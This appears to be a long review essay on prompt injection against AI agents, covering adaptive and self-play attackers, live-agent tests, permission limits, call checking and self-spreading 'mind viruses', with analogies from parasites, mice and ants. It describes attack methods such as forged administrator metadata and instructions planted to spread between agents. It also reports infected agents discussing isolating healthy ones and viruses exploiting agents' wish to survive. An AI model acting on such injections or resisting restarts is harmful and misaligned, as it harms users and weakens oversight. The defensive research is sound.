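AutoPI builds its attacks from the taxonomy used to measure its coverage, which gives it an advantage. Damianakis and Psounis partly address this by labelling every attacker's successful injections from the text alone and adding a measure of variety that doesn't use the taxonomy. Their attacks use one sub-technique at a time, whereas a typical handwritten injection combines three techniques.

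Their argument for measuring coverage doesn't depend on this taxonomy. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a test that omits the technique a model handles worst will overstate the model's robustness. They cite an example from Google's report on Gemini 4. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use fake conversation turns. The general attacker could also use fake turns, but evidently didn't explore them thoroughly.

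### Training the attacker and defender together

A fixed collection of attacks soon becomes little use for improving defences further. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) first showed that the resulting protection can be narrow. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the harmful action came several steps later, as part of a plausible workflow, but kept the same goal and target tool. The attacks' success rate rose from 6% to 21% against Meta SecAlign, and from 8% to 54% against TSGuard, which checks each tool call.

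Their system, CoDeL, alternates between attack and defence. In each round, a search program looks for injections that still work on the current model, preferring those that take longest to show their effect. The model then trains on them, with rewards for refusing the injected goal and for making progress on the user's task. To see what each side contributed, Yang and colleagues also ran the process with one side unable to change:

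| What could change | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender | 29.4% | 3.2% in the tenth round |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% at the end |

The defender improved fastest when it trained against an attacker that never changed, but what it learned was less useful against other attacks. On the main AgentDojo test, attacks on it succeeded 9.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the defender trained against a changing attacker. The second defender also had the lowest attack success rates of the four defences tested, at 8.1% and 12.4%, on two sets of adaptive attacks it hadn't trained on. This is fairly strong evidence that training against a changing attacker works better, although the defenders were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

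OpenAI has used the same principle on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that starts from GPT-5.5 and trains by self-play. It drafts an injection, tries it on a defending model, reads the result and revises the injection. It earns a reward if its final version works, while the defenders earn rewards for resisting and for finishing the user's task. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

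In early trials with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. With many defenders that had different strengths, it learned to look for each one's weakness. Many of the attacks that an early version designed for one of nine models didn't transfer to the other eight. These results support He and colleagues' explanation, because the defenders an attacker practises on affect how varied its attacks become.

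GPT-Red found more successful attacks on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition than the human participants had. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by adding false metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

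OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model was below 4%, and none of the competition's human attacks worked. GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks that the researchers had kept out of its training, including the strongest half of GPT-Red's, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of them depending on the test. The Hacker News (2026) also reports a sixfold drop in failures since GPT-5.5, but only for direct injections, in which the attacker is the user.

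Other attackers may succeed more often than GPT-Red did. The automated attacker of Shilov and colleagues, described earlier, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna 36% of the time. OpenAI treats this kind of defence as continuing work. In an earlier post on its Atlas browser agent, it describes a "rapid response loop" in which it searches for new attacks internally and releases fixes, ideally before criminals find them.

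### Attackers also learn

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed how misleading tests with fixed attacks can be. They revised their attacks to get past twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The revised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Models have become much more robust since then, and attacks have become much stronger. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini models against groups of cooperating agents. Each attack used eight teams of two agents, and each agent could test up to 20 injections, for a maximum of 320 per attack. The agents shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. Each team started with a strategy, often one that had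 worked before.

The 100 scenarios tested whether attackers could make the agent take a harmless action that the user hadn't requested. In one, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attackers try to make it record a set of vital signs in a health tracker. The researchers chose harmless actions so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising that a request was dangerous. They also switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini. The results therefore measure the model's own ability to ignore an attacker's instructions, and probably overstate how often an attacker could get a deployed Gemini agent to do something harmful.

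This table shows the share of scenarios in which each defender resisted 150 attempts.

| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

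Gemini 4 Argon resisted the three weaker Gemini attackers in every scenario, but resisted attackers of its own strength in only 87% of scenarios. This fell to 66% when attackers used their full budget of 320 attempts. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in 1% of scenarios at the full budget.

The perfect scores against weaker attackers do not quite hold across the paper's tests. Another table gives Argon 99.1% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 92% when that attacker could read Argon's private reasoning. Still, a test with a weak attacker would have suggested that Argon was practically immune. This is also a reason to be cautious about PIPETTE's results, which relied on a much smaller attacking model.

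The attackers also benefited from memory. Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash against Argon agents that started without any stored strategies. Gemini resisted in 35% of scenarios when the agents couldn't save what worked, but in only 5% when they could save successful strategies and use them in later scenarios. AgentAntibody uses memory to help the defender, but an attacker with memory has the advantage of knowing for certain which of its attempts succeeded.

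### What a small success rate adds up to

An attack success rate of 0.5% sounds low, and it was the rate per attempt for the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success (*p* = 0.005), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% for 10 attempts, 53% for 150 and 80% for 320. An attacker who can make as many attempts as the agents in Google DeepMind's study would probably succeed.

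Real attempts aren't independent, however, and the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. Some scenarios are much harder to break than others. The competition averaged roughly 500 attempts for each combination of model and scenario. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, participants should have broken the most resistant model in about 92% of scenarios, but they broke it in 35%. Its failures were concentrated in certain scenarios, where the risk to a user was much higher than a 0.5% chance per attempt suggests.

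Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Argon's resistance fell from 87% after 150 attempts to 66% after 320. If its chance of failing on each attempt had stayed constant, resistance would have fallen only to about 74%. With only 100 scenarios, this difference could be partly chance, but we would expect it from agents that share notes.

A test of prompt injection should report the success rate per attempt, how many attempts the attacker had, and in how many scenarios an attack eventually succeeded. Limiting attempts on the live system may help, since each failure gives the defender a chance to notice. But attackers can often practise on their own copy of the same model, where the defender can't see the failures, and send the victim only an injection that works.

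### The Red Queen

Biologists call coevolution "Red Queen" when each side has to keep adapting just to hold its position. Leigh Van Valen took the name in 1973 from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen has to run to stay where she is. In one common form, parasites adapt to the most common type of host. Rarer types then do better and spread, until the parasites adapt to them too.

In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker and colleagues revived dormant water fleas and bacterial parasites from successive layers of mud. Parasites infected water fleas from their own layer more often than water fleas from the layers just before or after it. This is evidence that the parasites had kept up with their hosts without becoming better at infecting water fleas in general.

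Wallace and colleagues paired attackers and defenders from different stages of GPT-Red's self-play training and found that later attackers were almost always better against every version of the defender. An attacker trained against a single unchanging defender was more like the pond parasites, because it worked mainly on that defender. Self-play seems to have built up general skill, perhaps because the attacker kept meeting varied opponents. A parasite lineage, by contrast, may lose an adaptation once the hosts it suited have disappeared.

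The comparison also fails because one advance can strengthen both sides. Argon was both the strongest defender and the strongest attacker in the Gemini tests, whereas a healthier water flea doesn't give its parasites better tools. A company that releases a more capable model may therefore make its older agents less safe. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out for 150 attempts against attackers of its own strength in 73% of scenarios, but against Argon in only 34%.

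Unlike a host, a developer can sometimes leave the arms race with attackers. For example, a fixed payment rule like ScopeGate's doesn't have to change each time attackers find more persuasive wording.

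## Limiting damage and spread

In Google DeepMind's tests, attackers who used all 320 attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, in about a third of scenarios. Anyone who deploys an agent should therefore plan for some attacks to succeed. They should limit what one successful attack can do and, when agents exchange messages, stop it from reaching the next agent.

### Tolerance in mice with malaria

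Botanists distinguished tolerance from resistance in the late nineteenth century, but animal biologists didn't measure the two separately until more than a hundred years later. In *Disentangling genetic variation for resistance and tolerance to infectious diseases in animals*, Råberg, Sim and Read (2007) used 152 mice from five inbred strains. They infected most of the mice with one of three strains of rodent malaria, left the rest uninfected, and recorded each mouse's peak parasite density, lowest red blood cell count and lowest weight.

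A strain of mouse is resistant if it has few parasites. Tolerance is harder to measure, because one strain may be heavier or healthier than another even without malaria. Råberg and colleagues therefore defined tolerance by how steeply a strain's health declines as its parasites increase, with a shallower slope meaning greater tolerance.

The five strains differed in both resistance and tolerance, and the more resistant a strain was, the less tolerant it was. Chance alone would produce a perfect reversal of the two rankings once in 120 times, so the result is suggestive, but more strains are needed to confirm it. A quarter of the infected mice died, and the main analysis of tolerance left out those that died before they began to recover. The researchers suggest that an aggressive immune response may kill more parasites but also do more damage to the mouse.

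An agent doesn't face this trade-off, because a payment limit doesn't make the model easier to fool. But the slope is a useful measure for agents too. An agent with a limit of $200 per payment can lose $200 to one successful injection and $2,000 to ten. Adding a $500 daily limit would not change the first loss but would cut the second to $500 if all ten came on the same day.

Read, Graham and Råberg (2008) point out in *Animal Defenses against Infectious Agents* that tolerance doesn't harm parasites, so it doesn't drive them to evolve a way around it. But a payment limit costs a thief money, so the thief may split one large payment into many small ones. They also note that tolerance doesn't make a parasite rarer and may make it more common. Similarly, an agent that can do little damage may still pass an injection on to one that can do a lot.

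### Fewer permissions

The principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises email needs to read messages, but not to send, delete or mark them. With read-only access, the assistant in the first example could not have marked the email about the contract deadline as read.

Least privilege is harder to apply to a general assistant, because nobody knows in advance what the user will ask for. Developers can grant permissions for one task and withdraw them afterwards, but leaving all permissions on is easier.

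Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is a simpler test. It concerns three things an agent might be able to do:

- process input that an attacker could have written
- use private data or sensitive systems
- change something or communicate with the outside world

Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities in a session unless a person supervises it. An ordinary email assistant has all three. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or require the user's approval before it sends or changes anything.

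The Rule of Two is a good way to spot a dangerous design, but a design that passes isn't necessarily safe. An agent that reads web pages and posts on a company's public account but has no access to private data could still publish an attacker's message. The rule also applies to one session at a time, so a poisoned memory could carry an attacker's text into a later session that appears to have only two of the abilities.

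### Checking a call before it runs

Permissions determine which tools an agent can use, but the agent can still make a harmful call to a permitted tool. ScopeGate therefore checks each call against fixed rules. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to detect whether outside text caused the call.

At each step, their system has the agent predict which tools it may need next. If the agent then chooses a different tool, ActGuard looks for a passage in earlier tool results that explains the change. It hides one passage at a time and calculates

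Δ = ln(P(chosen tool) / P′(chosen tool)) − ln(P(expected tool) / P′(expected tool))

where P is a tool's probability with the passage present and P′ is its probability with the passage hidden. (ActGuard also adjusts for the length of the tools' names.) Suppose the agent was expected to open the calendar but is about to send an email. With a certain paragraph present, the probabilities are 60% for the email and 20% for the calendar. With it hidden, they are 3% and 70%. Then Δ = 3.00 + 1.25 = 4.25, so the paragraph strongly favours the email.

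A colleague's legitimate request would also produce a high score, so a second language model examines the paragraph, and ActGuard removes it only if that model judges it to be an injection. The agent then chooses again. Even if the tool was expected, ActGuard traces arguments such as addresses back to the text they came from.

On AgentDyn, ActGuard kept attack success low with three agent models while completing nearly as many tasks as an undefended agent did without attacks. Predicting one step at a time seems important. Without an attack, these predictions scored 59% to 72% on the researchers' measure of planning effectiveness, compared with 10% to 16% for a plan of the whole task. But a language model still makes the final judgement, and a plausible story could mislead it. By default, a smaller model calculates the probabilities, which may differ from the agent's own.

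### LivePI

Most of the tests described so far used simulated mailboxes and bank accounts. For *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) set up OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, on a real server. They gave it working email and chat accounts, a browser and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They tested 169 attacks, each designed to make the agent do one of five things: send out wallet secrets, turn off the firewall, run an attacker's program, forward a summary of the inbox or transfer cryptocurrency.

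The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded without an added defence.

| Location of the attack | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email | 50 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Local file | 50 | 0 | 12 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| Code repository | 4 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
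| Online tutorial | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 169 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |

Group chat was the worst channel because OpenClaw passed on messages from anyone in the group as if the user had written them, though it labelled tool results correctly. This accounts for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Without the group chats, the attack success rate would be about 2% for Opus but still 23% for Gemini. A better model can't be expected to make up for software that presents strangers' messages as the user's.

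Zhao and colleagues then added two layers of defence to the agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex. The first searches incoming text for known signs of injection. The second applies fixed rules to every tool call and either allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. The researchers wrote seven of these rules for this setup, covering, for example, access to the wallet's credentials. The defence reduced the number of successful attacks from 46 to zero.

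The defence interfered little with ordinary work. In a separate set of 123 harmless tasks, it sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. However, the researchers designed the rules for the attacks in the benchmark, and the seven special rules did not cover many of the tools in the harmless tasks. An agent with more sensitive access would probably need more reviews. In reporting zero successful attacks, the researchers also counted every attack sent for review as stopped, which assumes that the person would have refused it.

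### Approval by habit

People who receive many approval requests may stop reading them. At the rate Zhao and colleagues measured, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day would ask for approval about nine times a day. If one real attack a month led to a request, the user would see roughly 270 harmless requests for every harmful one.

Asking for approval can help less if the reviewer is careless. If all 46 successful attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex had gone to a reviewer who approved one in five without looking, about nine would have gone ahead, and the attack success rate would have been roughly 5% instead of zero.

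The objection is a reason to ask less often, but not to stop asking. Fixed rules can decide many cases without the user, such as payments to known suppliers or attempts to turn off the firewall. When a request is necessary, ordinary software should write it from the tool call, showing the actual recipient and amount. If the agent writes the request, the injection can influence the explanation as well as the action. Some attacks in LivePI included an invented history of approvals, which an agent could repeat to the user without detecting that it was false.

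A company can also measure how carefully its staff read these requests by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that they should refuse, as many companies already do with fake phishing emails. The attack success rate should then include the harmful requests that staff would probably approve.

### Actions that can be undone

An agent needs less supervision if its mistakes are reversible. It can move files to a recycling bin instead of deleting them, save earlier versions of documents, and hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. A bank can delay a payment to a new account until the next day. These measures don't require anyone to recognise an injection in advance.

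Reversible actions still require someone to notice the damage in time. Marking an email as read takes one click to reverse, but a user who doesn't know about the email will not reverse it. The agent's summary may not help, because many successful attacks also conceal what happened. A separate program could send the user a daily list of the messages the agent has marked, moved or deleted.

Some actions can't be undone. The five attack goals in LivePI include turning off a firewall, which can be reversed, and sending a stranger a summary of a private inbox, which can't. Human approval is therefore most valuable for disclosures and for payments that can't be cancelled. If users also have to approve reversible actions, they have less attention left for the irreversible ones.

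### Injections that copy themselves

A self-copying injection makes an agent do what the attacker wants and pass the injection to other agents. In early 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated one called Morris II, named after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It spread between email assistants that stored incoming messages and retrieved them when writing replies, so an infected message could end up in a reply to somebody else.

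*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) extended the idea to agents that work together. One agent might read a document, another search a database and a third run code. An attacker who reached only the first could use a self-copying injection to have the second add private data and the third send it away. When each agent saw only messages from the agents before it, an injection that didn't copy itself had trouble getting past the second agent.

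Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of up to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The injection reached all 50 in about 11 rounds, but its spread depended on whether the agents recalled it. Each agent recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, and a language model judged the importance. The model gave the injection an average of 1.9 out of 10, and the infection died out after three rounds. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model to give the injection a 10, it always did, and the infection spread through the town.

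Labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. Marking the text with a special symbol, as in datamarking, at first stopped every attack, but 76% succeeded once the researchers adapted the injection. The two defences together stopped every attack the researchers tried. The researchers wrote the attacks by hand and tested them on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would fare.

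### Mind viruses

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL tested newer models. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes an agent spread it to others. They had a language model write candidates, kept those that spread best and revised them over several generations.

In one experiment, six coding agents shared a project, and one of them started with a mind virus in its instructions. That agent could only send messages. Viruses that promoted harmless causes, such as the welfare of whales, spread more easily than those that promoted the dominance of AI or of a particular country. Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea of AI dominance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Adoption was low when the infected agent could reach the rest of the group only through one other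 agent.

The second experiment tested whether a virus could survive a long chain of agents. Two agents talked for ten turns each, and then the software erased their contexts. An infected agent could carry the virus into its next conversation only by saving it in a file. The researchers created four viruses that also included an instruction to act, ranging from saving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting the user's files. All four spread from agent to agent at a fairly steady rate.

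Where an agent saved the virus greatly affected how often it spread. Each agent had a file of standing instructions that it could edit and that loaded automatically at startup. Agents that saved the virus there infected the next agent 55% of the time. Those that saved it in another file did so only 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned the virus. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions would therefore be a sensible use of least privilege, though attackers might then find viruses better suited to other files.

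More capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the virus was already in its instructions, and warned the other agent instead. GPT-5.4 was about as vulnerable as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task spread the viruses less, mainly because the work distracted them.

The most effective defence was one paragraph added to an agent's instructions. It warned that some agents had picked up ideas that spread themselves, and told the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. With this warning, the four viruses stopped spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to develop new viruses that could get past it. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, none had spread beyond the first new agent, and most had failed to reach that one. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the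 virus from their files.

This is a surprisingly good result for a warning that the researchers never refined. It probably works because these viruses must contain an open request to be passed on, which is exactly what the warning describes. The warning offers no obvious protection against an ordinary injection designed to trigger a single payment without spreading. A jailbreak that made the agent ignore its instructions might also defeat it. A warned agent might refuse legitimate requests to pass something on, such as a manager's message for the whole team, so a test of the warning should include some of these.

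Self-copying injections don't yet seem to be spreading successfully in public. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found about 2,000 that were attempts to start something like a mind virus. In the clearest case, seven automated accounts wrote most of the posts. A few other agents joined in, but activity ended soon after the seven stopped.

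### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new infections that each infected individual causes. In its simplest form,

R = contacts per day × chance of transmission per contact × days infectious

Suppose an infected agent contacts four others a day, has a 25% chance of infecting each, and stays infected for two days. It then infects an average of R = 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 others, and the tenth round of infections alone would add about 1,000. If the developer halves both the contacts and the chance of transmission, R = 2 × 0.125 × 2 = 0.5, and the outbreak would reach an average of two agents in total, including the first.

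Neither measure would be enough by itself, since halving only one would leave R at 1. Two imperfect defences can therefore end an outbreak that either alone would only slow. Restarting every agent from a clean copy once a day instead of every two days would also halve R by shortening the infection, provided the clean copy didn't include the infected files.

In the chain experiment, a virus in the standing instructions had a 55% chance of spreading in each conversation. An outbreak would grow if each infected agent talked to more than about two uninfected agents (1/0.55 = 1.8) before being cleaned. A virus in another file had a 17% chance of spreading, so the threshold would be about six (1/0.17 = 5.9). The experiment couldn't show whether an outbreak would grow, because the researchers fixed the number of conversations at each step.

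The warning doesn't have to reach every agent either. If it makes a share *v* of them immune and agents meet at random, R falls to R × (1 − *v*). With R = 2, protecting more than half would end the outbreak. But real agents don't meet at random. A coordinating agent that talks to all the others can infect far more agents than average, so it should be among the first to receive the warning.

### Social immunity in ants

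Ants live close together and are closely related, which should make their colonies easy targets for disease. They have group defences that biologists call social immunity. For instance, workers groom one another, which removes fungal spores but can also spread them.

Stroeymeyt and colleagues (2018), in *Social network plasticity decreases disease transmission in a eusocial insect*, tracked the movements of black garden ants before and after exposing some of them to a fungus. Both the exposed ants and their nestmates changed their behaviour, and simulations showed that the new pattern of contacts helped contain the disease. The review *The Mechanisms of Social Immunity Against Fungal Infections in Eusocial Insects* reports that the colony divided more sharply into groups and that the exposed foragers had less contact with the rest. *Social networks buffer sickness* adds that nurses moved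 the young deeper into the nest, and that no queen died in the nine days after exposure.

*Immune challenges increase network centrality in a queenless ant* reports that in another ant species, immune-challenged workers instead became more central to their colony's network. More contact might let nestmates give them more care, but it could also spread a real infection.

Some ants also destroy infected young. In 2018, Christopher Pull and colleagues showed that workers of the invasive garden ant detect pupae with a fatal fungal infection before the fungus can spread. The workers pull the pupa from its cocoon, bite holes in it and spray it with acid, which kills both the pupa and the fungus. In 2025, Erika Dawson and colleagues found that fatally infected worker pupae help trigger this response by changing their smell when adult workers are nearby. When the researchers transferred this smell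 to healthy pupae, the workers pulled those from their cocoons too. Queen pupae, which are better at fighting the infection, did not give the signal.

### Ant defences in software

The changing contact network has a partial counterpart in agent systems. Software can easily cut an agent off from the others, and both groups of researchers found that injections spread less when agents had fewer direct connections. But the researchers fixed the connections in advance, so their results support limiting contacts in general, not rearranging them after an alarm. Cutting agents off from each other also stops them from working together.

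Ordinary software or a person, rather than the agents, should decide which agents to quarantine, because an infected majority could otherwise isolate the healthy ones. In the coding experiment, agents infected with harmful viruses often discussed "purging" or isolating those that hadn't joined them.

Destroying infected pupae corresponds to deleting an infected agent and restarting it from a clean copy. This is the most practical of the three ant defences, and it works if the copy and its files really are clean. Ants have a few days to find an infected pupa before it becomes contagious, whereas an agent can infect another with its next message. If many agents are already infected, the developer may have to restart them all at once because, as Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, any left running could reinfect the others.

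The dying pupa's signal has the least developed counterpart in AI agents. An infected agent can't be relied on to report itself, because the injection may include an instruction not to. But Dong and colleagues found that a simple classifier could detect an injection from a model's activations even while the agent was obeying it. Such a classifier could raise the alarm without the agent's cooperation. It would first have to withstand attackers who know about it and produce few enough false alarms that it didn't keep shutting down uninfected agents.

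A pupa's self-sacrifice needs an evolutionary explanation. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection can favour a costly act if

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the individual, *b* is the benefit to a relative, and *r* is how closely the two are related. A pupa that is going to die anyway gives up almost nothing, and the nestmates it protects share many of its genes. Even a small benefit to them is enough.

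Nothing similar has to evolve in agents, because a developer can restart one at any time. The new copy will have the same abilities and lack only the work and memories that nobody saved separately. The decision to restart shouldn't depend on the infected agent's agreement. Many of the mind viruses persuaded agents to copy them by appealing to a wish to survive when their context was erased, and an agent persuaded this way might argue against a restart.
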